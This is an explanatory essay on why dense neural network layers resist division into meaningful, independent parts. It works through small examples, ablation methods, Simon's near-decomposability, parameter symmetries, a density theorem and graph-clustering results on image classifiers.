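# Why dense neural networks are hard to divide into meaningful, independent parts

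## Dense layers and what it means to take a network apart

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The input numbers might encode an image or a piece of text, and the output numbers might encode a label or a prediction of the next word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules in between by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides which part of the network should do what. Researchers would like to find parts in a trained network, perhaps one that handles grammar and another that does arithmetic, and to study one without having to understand all the others. The most basic kind of layer, the dense layer, makes this hard because it connects every input to every output.

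### The dense layer

A dense layer, or fully connected layer, is a layer in which a weight connects every input to every output. In symbols:

y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each output, b is a list of constants (the biases), and f is a nonlinearity, a simple function applied to each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Dense Layers*, a page in an online guidebook to neural networks, defines the layer as only the multiplication and the bias, without f, but this difference doesn't affect anything below. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, and its value is the number f outputs for that unit.

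A layer with two inputs and three neurons is small enough to compute by hand. Take the input x = (2, 1):

```
neuron 1:    1·2 + (−1)·1 + 0  =   1   →  1
neuron 2:  0.5·2 +    1·1 + 1  =   3   →  3
neuron 3:   −1·2 +    1·1 + 0  =  −1   →  0
```

A second set of weights, this time with no biases and no nonlinearity, turns the three neurons into two outputs:

```
output 1:  2·1 +    1·3 + (−1)·0  =   5
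output 2:  1·1 + (−1)·3 +    3·0  =  −2
```

This network can't be cut into two halves that each produce one of the outputs, because both outputs depend on all three neurons, and all three neurons depend on both inputs. Larger layers are harder to divide, since a layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m weights. The example in *Dense Layers* has 64 inputs and 128 outputs, so it has 8,192 weights. The guidebook describes the lack of built-in structure as the point of the design, because a layer with almost no assumptions can learn almost any computation.

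Without the nonlinearity, the two steps above would reduce to one, because multiplying by two tables in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to think individual neurons are special.

### Where dense layers sit in a language model

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update as

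r(next) = r + Δ(attention) + Δ(MLP)

The MLP block is the dense part. It consists of a matrix up to the neurons, a nonlinearity, and a matrix back down to the width of the stream, so the hand-computed example above is an MLP block in miniature. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the plain version as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The same paper proposed the gated version that many open models now use, SwiGLU:

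(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Two matrices, W and V, each produce one number per neuron. The block applies Swish, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, to the first number. Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies the result by the second number to get the neuron's value. Gating therefore changes how the block computes each neuron's value but not how dense the layer is. A third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to compensate. In the model he tested, with a stream of width 768, that meant 2,048 neurons instead of 3,072, and both versions have about 4.7 million weights per block. The gated version predicted missing text slightly better (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026)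 lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that adopted SwiGLU, but describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood.

Attention blocks are more visibly divided into parts than MLP blocks. Each consists of several attention heads, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the usual formula for the block is equivalent to running every head separately and adding up the results. Each head also works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily avoid interfering with each other's information. Elhage and colleagues made considerable progress in understanding small transformers made only of attention blocks. They reported much less success with MLP blocks and called this a major weakness of their work.

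The residual stream extends the dense connections of MLP blocks across the depth of the network. Because blocks communicate by adding to the stream, multiplying the output matrix of an early block by the input matrix of a much later one gives a direct weight from any neuron in the first to any neuron in the second. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. In effect, a neuron in layer 3 is connected to every neuron in layer 40. Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Their contributions must therefore overlap, which is one form of superposition.

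Some of the largest recent models no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel copies, which the model mixes between layers in proportions that depend partly on the input. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, applies learned weightings to the outputs of earlier layers. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and its deepest layers combine at most nine sources: summaries of earlier blocks, the current block so far, and the original input. These changes may matter for tracing an output back to its causes, which relies on the stream being a simple sum.

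### Layers with some separation built in

Designers can leave out some of the connections in a network. In a convolutional layer, the standard layer for images before transformers, each unit receives only a small patch of the picture, and the same few weights apply at every position. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image, a unit with a 3 × 3 patch has nine weights, while a dense unit has 784. But this only separates the computation by location. At each position, a typical convolutional layer still connects every input channel to every output channel, so nothing keeps the detection of fur separate from the detection of wheels.

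Mixture of experts goes further by replacing the single MLP block with many separate ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum, y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, in which the weight g is zero for every expert the router did not pick. Developers now build the biggest open models this way to save computation, since only the selected experts process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights and biases together) and uses 49 billion of them on any one token. Kimi announced K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and 16 of 896 experts active at a time.

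Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into experts, but the boundaries between experts need not match the boundaries between functions. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six models by how much each contributed to the output on text from a given domain, such as medicine, mathematics or code. The top 6.25% of neurons for a domain were fairly stable. The sets found using two samples from the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. These neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but each expert held important neurons for several domains.

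That is a problem for anyone hoping to find an expert for a whole domain, such as medicine. It is less of a problem if experts have narrower jobs, as Herbst and colleagues argue. One of their examples is an expert for closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In either case, each expert is still a dense network, so the problem of dividing a dense network remains within each expert.

### Weights, activations and ablation

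A trained network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the values that neurons and other units take on a particular input, and they change with every token. In the small example, 0.5 is a weight, and the list (1, 3, 0) is the layer's activations on the input (2, 1). That list is also a point in three-dimensional space, and a direction in this activation space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program. In that comparison, the activations are the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Researchers can look for parts in the weights or in the activations, and they may find different parts in each.

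The standard experiment on a suspected part is ablation, which means switching the part off or replacing it and seeing what changes in the network's behaviour. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over some collection of inputs. The choice of method can change how important a part appears. Take neuron 2 in the example, whose value was 3, and suppose that it averages 2 over all inputs. Zero ablation moves the outputs from (5, −2) to (2, 1), a change of 3 in each. Mean ablation moves them to (4, −1), a change of 1 in each, so the neuron looks three times as important under zero ablation.

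Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that replacing a part's value can do more than delete the information the part carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then receive a value that suggests a different input, or a combination of values that never occurred in training, and produce nonsense. To reduce this problem, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage and use it as the replacement. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to somebody, and the model should supply "John" as the next word. For the median attention head or MLP block, their method did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean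 ablation.

So zero ablation mostly measured disruption in that test, and only a small share of the effect came from losing the component's own information. The same bias appears when researchers look for the smallest set of components that can do a task alone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that researchers have to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain good performance. An ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter replaced the component's output with.

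### What would count as a part

Ordinary software shows what researchers are hoping for. Here is the core of a payroll program:

```
gross = hours_worked(timesheet) × hourly_rate
tax   = income_tax(gross)
pay   = gross − tax
```

When the government changes the tax bands, a programmer rewrites `income_tax` and leaves the rest of the program alone. A tester can run that function by itself on ten thousand salaries. An auditor who suspects that the program overtaxes low earners can read its forty lines of tax code and ignore the other forty thousand. This works because the function does one thing and exchanges little with the rest of the program, taking in one number and returning another.

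A useful part of a neural network should do one job that a person can describe and interact little with the rest of the network. A researcher should also be able to remove it, or study it alone, and learn something true about the whole. Meeting all three conditions at once is difficult, though each is easy to meet if the others are ignored. For example, the entire network has nothing else to interact with, and anyone can delete a single weight.

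If a network could be divided into meaningful, independent parts, an auditor could examine the part that controls whether it refuses a request, instead of sampling its behaviour on millions of prompts and hoping the sample was representative. An engineer could correct an outdated fact without disturbing the facts stored near it. A mathematician could prove that one part always behaves within certain limits, which is much easier for a small component than for a whole model.

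*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test of whether a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, can be decomposed. The components, put back together, must agree with the original network on nearly all inputs close to a decision boundary, where a tiny change would flip the answer. This rules out arbitrary divisions. The components must also overlap little with each other, and each must be smaller than the original, which rules out a copy of the whole network. Language models largely passed and vision models often failed. When a network passed, verifying its components was easier than verifying the whole.

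This is encouraging, but each component is a trimmed network that scores a set of categories. That is closer to giving every department its own cut-down copy of the payroll program than to splitting the program into functions. The method divides the network by its outputs and doesn't explain how the network computes them.

### Three different claims

People who call dense networks indivisible may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another. They may mean that the wiring has no parts, that the trained network has no parts, or that nobody has found the parts. A single layer with four inputs and four outputs is enough to pull these apart. Suppose that training leaves it with these weights:

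```
a  b  0  0
c  d  0  0
0  0  e  f
0  0  g  h
```

The wiring has no parts, because the architecture allows all sixteen connections. The trained layer plainly has two, since half the weights are zero and the top half never interacts with the bottom half. Now list the same inputs and outputs in a different order:

```
a  0  b  0
0  e  0  f
c  0  d  0
0  g  0  h
```

The computation is the same and still has two parts, but they are harder to see. If the table had four thousand rows, and small numbers in place of the zeros, a person could study it for a long time and conclude that there were no parts.

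The three claims need different evidence. Inspecting the architecture before training is enough to settle whether the wiring has parts. Showing that a trained network has no parts would require ruling out every way of dividing it, including ways nobody has thought of, and a single failed experiment falls far short of that. The claim that nobody has found the parts is about current methods, and a better method could make it false. Lee and colleagues make a similar point when they call decomposability "a property, not a procedure", meaning that whether a network can be divided doesn't depend on whether a given algorithm manages to divide it. If dense networks resist division, the cause could be the architecture, what training does to it, or the tools, and each calls for a different response.

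It also depends on what sort of thing one expects a part to be. Researchers have tried five candidates:

- A group of neurons, which belong together because they connect strongly to one another or because removing them damages one particular ability.
- A subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of a layer's activations, which need not line up with any neurons.
- A learned feature, usually a single direction that stands for one property of the input, which researchers find by training a second network on the activations of the first.
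- A single neuron, the smallest unit that the architecture itself marks out.
- A piece of the weights, one of many simple tables of numbers that add up to the network's own weights, only a few of which matter for any one input.

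## The argument that a fully connected layer has no natural parts

All five candidates face the same objection: a dense layer has no parts to find. People usually state this objection in fragments. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A natural part needs a boundary that few connections cross.
2. A dense layer connects every input to every output, so many connections cross any boundary one could draw.
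3. The architecture treats all the hidden neurons in a layer alike, so it gives no reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another.
4. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and never rewards keeping computations separate.
5. So a dense layer has no part to isolate.

Much of the problem with the argument is that premises 2 and 3 describe a layer before training, while the conclusion describes the trained network.

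Milder versions of this argument are common. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) opens by noting that people often consider learned weights "devoid of scrutable internal structure". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks don't naturally decompose into the components of their architecture. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers seem too coarse. But they still ask what the right parts are, and don't conclude that there are none.

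### Two ancestors of the argument

The idea that parts need weak boundaries goes back at least to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

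In a table of the rates of heat flow between cubicles, with the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal. Every other entry is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over short periods, each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Over longer periods, a room affects the others only through its average temperature. Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, and warned that any that aren't may largely escape human understanding. A dense layer seems to be one of the exceptions, because every input is connected to every output.

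Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made a related argument about beliefs. In everyday psychology, a person can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else, and it makes sense to ask which of two beliefs led somebody to act. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, it contains no such separate beliefs.

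Ramsey and colleagues' example, Network A, had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, with 68 connections in all. They trained it on 16 sentences, ten of them true ("dogs have fur") and six false ("fish have fleas"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Many weights and hidden units contributed to each answer, and each weight helped with many sentences. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no identifiable piece of Network B stood for the extra sentence. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a network like this used one particular stored sentence to reach an answer.

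They limited this claim to networks that store information in a distributed way and whose hidden units have no clear meaning. Other networks of the time had units with clear meanings, so even in their argument, dense wiring alone was not enough to establish the claim. They also conceded that a hidden, separate encoding might exist and that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but they thought critics should have to show that one was likely to exist.

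The sentences Ramsey and colleagues used show how a network could have meaningful parts and still fail their test. All sixteen follow the rule that a sentence is true if it pairs a fish with a fish attribute, or a non-fish with a non-fish attribute. The input code makes both the type of animal and the type of attribute easy to detect. The third digit is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs each contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins and gills contain exactly two. A network could therefore classify all sixteen sentences correctly with one part that detects fish, another that detects fish attributes, and a step that compares them. The rule also gives the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set and which Network A judged correctly. Network A may have learned something messier, but a network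 that did learn the rule would have meaningful parts without having the separate parts for individual sentences that Ramsey and colleagues were looking for.

### Connections that carry little

Premise 2 is true of the wiring, but training can set a connection's weight to zero, as in the earlier four-by-four example. Simon's definition asks for less, since the links between parts only have to be weak. Suppose that the weights are these instead:

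```
2.00  1.50  0.01  0.02
1.00  3.00  0.02  0.01
0.01  0.02  2.50  1.00
0.02  0.01  1.50  2.00
```

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the first output is 3.53. Without the links from the other half, it would be 3.50, a difference of less than 1%.

In a wide layer, however, small weights can add up. If a neuron has 4,000 incoming links of size 0.01 from outside its group, and every input is 1, they contribute 40 when all the signs agree and typically about 0.6 when the signs are random. There is some evidence that many connections are dispensable. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2026) cites work in which removing 80–90% of a network's weights often left its accuracy on new data unchanged. The remaining connections may still be hard to separate into independent groups.

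Premise 1 has a different problem. It counts connections, when what matters is how much passes through them. Suppose that two neurons in one group, with values p and q, affect two neurons in another group through these weights:

```
1  2
3  6
```

The first receives p + 2q and the second receives three times as much. Four connections cross the boundary, but together they carry only one number. The same could be true of a million connections between two groups of a thousand neurons. In Simon's building, too, the rooms affect one another only through an average. In the payroll program, `income_tax` would be just as good a part if the computer used a thousand wires to deliver its one input. A group of neurons could be densely wired to its surroundings and still exchange very little information with them.

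### A theorem about weights that really are dense

Rauchwerger and colleagues asked what happens if no small set of weights is allowed to dominate. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists their 2026 paper as *Neural Networks With Dense Weights Are Not Universal Approximators*. "Dense weights" is the clearer description because the result depends on the sizes of the weights as well as the wiring. The researchers rejected the definition that Premise 2 relies on, which calls a network dense whenever a full table stores its connections, because every sparse network would then count as dense.

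Their theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, L, in which all the hidden layers have the same width. Each neuron takes a scaled average of its inputs instead of a sum:

hᵢ = ReLU( (1 / (d(L + 2))) · Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ) )

Here d is the number of units in the layer below, and the output layer uses the same formula without the ReLU. Every weight and bias must lie between −B and B, where B is at least L + 2 and does not grow with the width of the network. Doubling the width therefore halves the influence any one weight can have. Rauchwerger and colleagues call such networks strongly dense.

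The functions to approximate take inputs between 0 and 1, give outputs between −1 and 1, and are 1-Lipschitz, which means that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. Sufficiently wide networks with unrestricted weights can approximate all of these functions to any accuracy, but Rauchwerger and colleagues proved that strongly dense networks of any width cannot do so once the number of inputs passes a certain threshold. For at least one of these functions, no strongly dense network with the given L and B stays within 1/16 of the correct output on every input.

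The proof combines two facts. The first comes from the weak regularity lemma, a result about large graphs. It lets one sort the neurons of a strongly dense network into a limited number of groups, and replace the individual weights between two groups with a common value, without changing the output much. Any strongly dense network therefore behaves almost like one of a fixed size, however wide it is. The second fact is that approximating every function in the family to within ε takes at least

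c^(−1/2) · (6ε)^(−d₀/2)

parameters, where d₀ is the number of inputs and c is a constant. At ε = 1/8, this requirement grows by a third for every two extra inputs. With enough inputs, it exceeds the number of parameters in the fixed-size network.

"Enough" is a very large number here. With one output, the threshold is roughly

17 · 2¹⁴ · (L + 2)² · (2B)^(2L)

inputs, plus smaller terms. In the smallest case the theorem allows, L = 2 and B = 4, this comes to about 18 billion. A colour photograph of a million pixels has 3 million inputs. The fixed-size network is even further from anything practical, since at the precision used in the proof its width is more than 2 to the power of 536 million. Every real network is already far smaller than that, so the compression result has no practical use for simplifying one.

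Ordinary networks don't satisfy the limit on weights either, at least for a modest B. In ordinary notation, where neurons sum their inputs, the smallest case allows no weight larger than 1/d, which is about 0.0003 for a neuron with 3,072 inputs. Engineers typically start training with random weights of around 1/√d, or 0.018, about 55 times the limit. A high enough B would allow the weights of any particular network, but with L = 2 the threshold rises with the fourth power of B. Rauchwerger and colleagues suggest that common techniques, such as weight decay, often enforce density in practice. Weight decay steadily shrinks all the weights during training, but it doesn't impose a limit that tightens in proportion to the width.

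The theorem gives no reason to think that today's trained networks lack expressive power. It shows that keeping every weight uniformly small is a real restriction, and that a fully connected network can escape it only if some of its weights stand out. But those weights don't necessarily divide the network into modules. If each neuron had three strong connections to randomly chosen neurons, the network would be sparse, but it usually couldn't be divided cleanly. The groups in the proof aren't modules either, because each may interact strongly with others even though the neurons within it are nearly interchangeable.

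### Reordering, rescaling and rotating

Premise 3 is about symmetry, and the relevant symmetries are easy to write down. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the combined output of a layer's neurons as

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the input weights and bias of neuron j, σ is the nonlinearity, and aⱼ holds its output weights. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so moving neurons around, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer with n neurons has n! possible orders. That is 6 for three neurons, and a number with more than 9,000 digits for 3,072.

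There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to split n neurons into two groups. Each neuron can go into either group, which gives 2^n arrangements. Swapping the names of the groups doesn't change the split, so we halve that number, then subtract one for the case where a group is empty. Four neurons allow seven splits: four that separate one neuron from the other three, and three that make two pairs. Reordering the neurons can turn any pairing into any other, so the architecture provides no basis for choosing one. With 3,072 neurons, the number of splits has more than 900 digits, which is too many to test.

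The symmetry of a fully connected layer does not show that its trained weights lack parts. If a layer has two separate halves, reordering its neurons can hide them but cannot merge them. If the trained weights had the full symmetry of the architecture, every neuron would have the same weights, and a layer of 3,072 neurons could compute no more than a single neuron can. A layer that makes good use of its width must therefore have weights that break this symmetry. Engineers start training from random weights because neurons that begin identical ordinarily receive identical updates and stay identical.

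The possibility of reordering hidden units also weakens the comparison between Network A and Network B. Four hidden units can be ordered in 24 ways, so two copies of the same network could differ in nearly every position of their weight tables. Widespread differences between two networks' weights are therefore poor evidence that either one stores its knowledge holistically.

ReLU neurons have a second symmetry. If you multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, the layer's output doesn't change. In the small network worked through earlier, neuron 2 had input weights 0.5 and 1, a bias of 1, and output weights 1 and −1, so its value on the input (2, 1) was 3. Multiplying by ten gives input weights 5 and 10, a bias of 10, and a value of 30. With output weights of 0.1 and −0.1, the neuron still contributes 3 and −3. The size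 of a single weight therefore doesn't measure the strength of a connection. The product of an input weight and an output weight is a safer measure, since rescaling leaves it unchanged. SwiGLU blocks have a similar symmetry, because you can scale a neuron's column of V and undo the change in the down-projection matrix.

Purely linear spaces have far more freedom. Suppose that one block writes the vector (3, 1) to a two-dimensional residual stream, and that a later block reads the stream with weights (2, −1). It gets 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Now rotate both with this table:

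```
0.6  −0.8
0.8   0.6
```

The vector becomes (1, 3) and the reading weights become (2, 1), so the result is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 again. If every block that touches the stream makes the same change, nothing in the output reveals it. (Some normalization steps between blocks need a small adjustment first.) In such a space, even how dense a table looks depends on the choice of axes:

```
14  12
12  21
```

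This table has no zeros, but it turns (3, 4) into (90, 120), which is 30 times as long, and (−4, 3) into (−20, 15), which is 5 times as long. Along those two directions, it performs two separate multiplications. Any table of weights can be separated in this way if the axes for its inputs and outputs can be chosen independently. A single linear step can therefore always be divided into separate parts, but they may not mean anything.

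An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. Take the vector (0, 5). The rotation above turns it into (−4, 3), and a ReLU then gives (0, 3). In the opposite order, the ReLU leaves (0, 5) alone and the rotation gives (−4, 3). The results differ, and no later layer can repair the first one, because the ReLU has erased the −4. Godfrey and colleagues, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), worked out which changes a ReLU does allow. They looked for every invertible table A with a partner B such that

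ReLU(Ax) = B · ReLU(x) for all x

Only reorderings combined with positive rescalings qualify. They also showed that this set of changes is enough to recover the neuron axes, so the nonlinearity picks out only those axes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that researchers can design a measure for comparing networks that ignores the same changes, so that reordering the neurons doesn't count as a difference.

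Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an MLP block. The neurons' activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but the block's output, after the down-projection matrix, does not. Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. The architecture treats neurons alike, but it distinguishes them from arbitrary mixtures of neurons. It marks out thousands of very small candidate parts but doesn't specify how to group them.

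The architecture doesn't single out individual coordinates in the residual stream, so in theory they should be no more likely to encode information than random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why this prediction fails in practice. It tentatively attributed the failure to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the size of each update separately for each coordinate, which makes training depend on the choice of axes. According to Anthropic's summary, the paper confidently ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The finding is direct evidence that training can create structure that the architecture lacks, although a coordinate that stands out is not necessarily a meaningful part.

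### What training rewards

Chance alone would almost never separate a layer. To cut a layer with 64 inputs and 128 outputs into equal halves, 4,096 particular weights out of its 8,192 have to be near zero. Suppose, generously, that each weight independently has an even chance of being near zero. There are fewer than 2¹⁹² ways to choose the halves, so the probability that any of them works is below

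2¹⁹² × 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 2⁻³⁹⁰⁴

Simon made the same point more generally when he wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems. If trained networks have modules, something in training must produce them.

Simon uses a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such systems are nevertheless common in nature. Each builds watches with a thousand parts and has to put down his work whenever the phone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption each time they add a part, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex systems that grew out of stable smaller ones should therefore tend to have parts. A dense network has no such history, because all its weights are there from the start and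 training adjusts them together. It also has no need to limit its connections to save space and energy, as a brain does.

This makes premise 4 the most important one, but it is only partly right. The usual training objective depends on the outputs and does not reward separation, although researchers can add a term that does. Training can still favour separation indirectly. If two halves of a task are unrelated, connections between the units that handle them don't improve the outputs, and weight decay will tend to shrink those connections. The size of this effect has to be measured. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, for instance, training followed by pruning often left small image networks more clustered than chance but still "rather monolithic".

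Networks generalise by sharing computation between cases, according to what Sharkey and colleagues describe as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. Network A could classify "cats have legs" correctly without having seen it, presumably because what it had learned about dogs, cats and legs helped with the new combination. A network with sixteen sealed compartments, one per sentence, would have had no basis for classifying it. Sharing therefore counts against a separate part for every case, but it is compatible with parts that many cases use, as every employee's pay uses `income_tax` in the payroll program.

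The premises therefore support a much weaker conclusion than line 5: the wiring of a dense layer gives no information about how to group its neurons into parts, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such parts exist. Anyone who claims to have found them needs evidence from the trained weights or the network's behavior.

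## Modules in the pattern of connections

The simplest sign that training has separated a network into parts would be groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call this structural modularity in *Clustering units in neural networks*, and contrast it with functional modularity, which concerns how neurons behave while the network runs. Structural modularity is close to Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, and researchers can look for it using only the weights.

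### Cutting a graph of neurons

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a dense network as a graph. Each input, neuron and output is a node. Edges join nodes in neighbouring layers, and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two nodes. The graph leaves out biases.

They score a division of the graph into k groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

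n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the edge strengths at each node in X, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the volume discourages trivial answers such as cutting off a single neuron. All of that neuron's edges leave its group, so its term is 1, the highest possible value. The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group.

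Take a network with inputs a and b, hidden neurons c and d, and outputs e and f:

```
     c  d            e  f
a    4  1       c    4  1
b    1  4       d    1  4
```

Dividing the network into {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} cuts four edges of strength 1, so W is 4. The edge strengths at a, c and e add up to 5, 10 and 5, which gives the first group a volume of 20. The second group's volume is also 20. The n-cut is therefore 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4, and 20% of each group's connection strength leaves it. Dividing the network into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} is much worse, with an n-cut of 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.

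Spectral clustering finds a good split without testing every one. Give every node a number, then replace each number with the average of its neighbours' numbers, counting stronger edges more. If all the numbers are equal, nothing changes. Now give 1 to a, c and e, and −1 to b, d and f. The new value for a is (4·1 + 1·(−1))/5 = 0.6, and all the other numbers also shrink to 0.6 of their old size. Apart from the constant pattern, no pattern changes less than this one. The same thing happens in Simon's building, where differences between rooms outlast differences within them. The full procedure is:

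1. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where A is the table of edge strengths and D holds each node's total. L measures how much the averaging step changes each number.
2. Find the k patterns that change least (the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues).
3. Treat each node's values in those k patterns as its coordinates.
4. Group nodes that are close together, using a standard algorithm called k-means.

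In the example, a, c and e map to the point (1, 1), while b, d and f map to (1, −1). The two eigenvalues are 0 and 0.4. For two groups, the second eigenvalue is a lower limit on the n-cut, so no such split of this network has an n-cut below 0.4. In larger networks, the procedure usually gives only an approximate answer.

### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan and colleagues introduced this approach in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* and extended it in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. Their main dense networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers divided each network into 12 clusters.

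A network with a few large weights and many small ones will have some clusters by chance. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. They also trained networks with pruning, dropout, and L1 and L2 penalties. Pruning removed the smallest weights in stages during training until 90% of the weights were gone. Dropout switched off a random half of the neurons at each training step. The L1 and L2 penalties pushed weights towards zero, and the L2 penalty is closely related to weight decay. The percentages below are the average n-cuts for digits, divided by 12. Lower percentages mean better-separated clusters.

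| Training | Strength leaving a cluster | After shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 80.3% | 78.2% | 1 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 69.5% | 71.7% | 3 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |

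Plain training clusters the weights only slightly more than chance would. Even in the best case, about 70% of a typical cluster's connection strength goes to other clusters, so the clusters are far from independent. The figure would be about 92% for twelve equal groups chosen at random in a uniformly connected network.

The L2 results are also evidence about whether weight decay separates unrelated computations by shrinking the links between them. With the penalty and no pruning, clusters lost less of their strength than under plain training, but clusters in the shuffled networks lost even less. The penalty had made the weights more uneven without arranging them into groups. In small convolutional networks, however, the L2 penalty without pruning produced much stronger clustering than expected by chance, so its effect depends on the architecture.

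The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Filan and colleagues asked for two clusters instead of 12, none of their 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, even though only about 17% of the connection strength crossed the boundary. The algorithm was probably cutting between layers. If all the surviving weights were the same size, separating the pixels and first hidden layer from everything else would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the 0.33 measured in the networks trained on digits. Any layered network can be cut this way, whatever it has learned, so a low n-cut is little evidence of modules without the shuffled comparison.

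One experiment suggests that the clusters sometimes reflect separate jobs. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into one image and trained the network to give the last digit of their sum, a task that favors processing the two halves separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.46, against 9.18 for the shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap almost vanished (8.92 against 9.04). The same change made much less difference with images of clothing.

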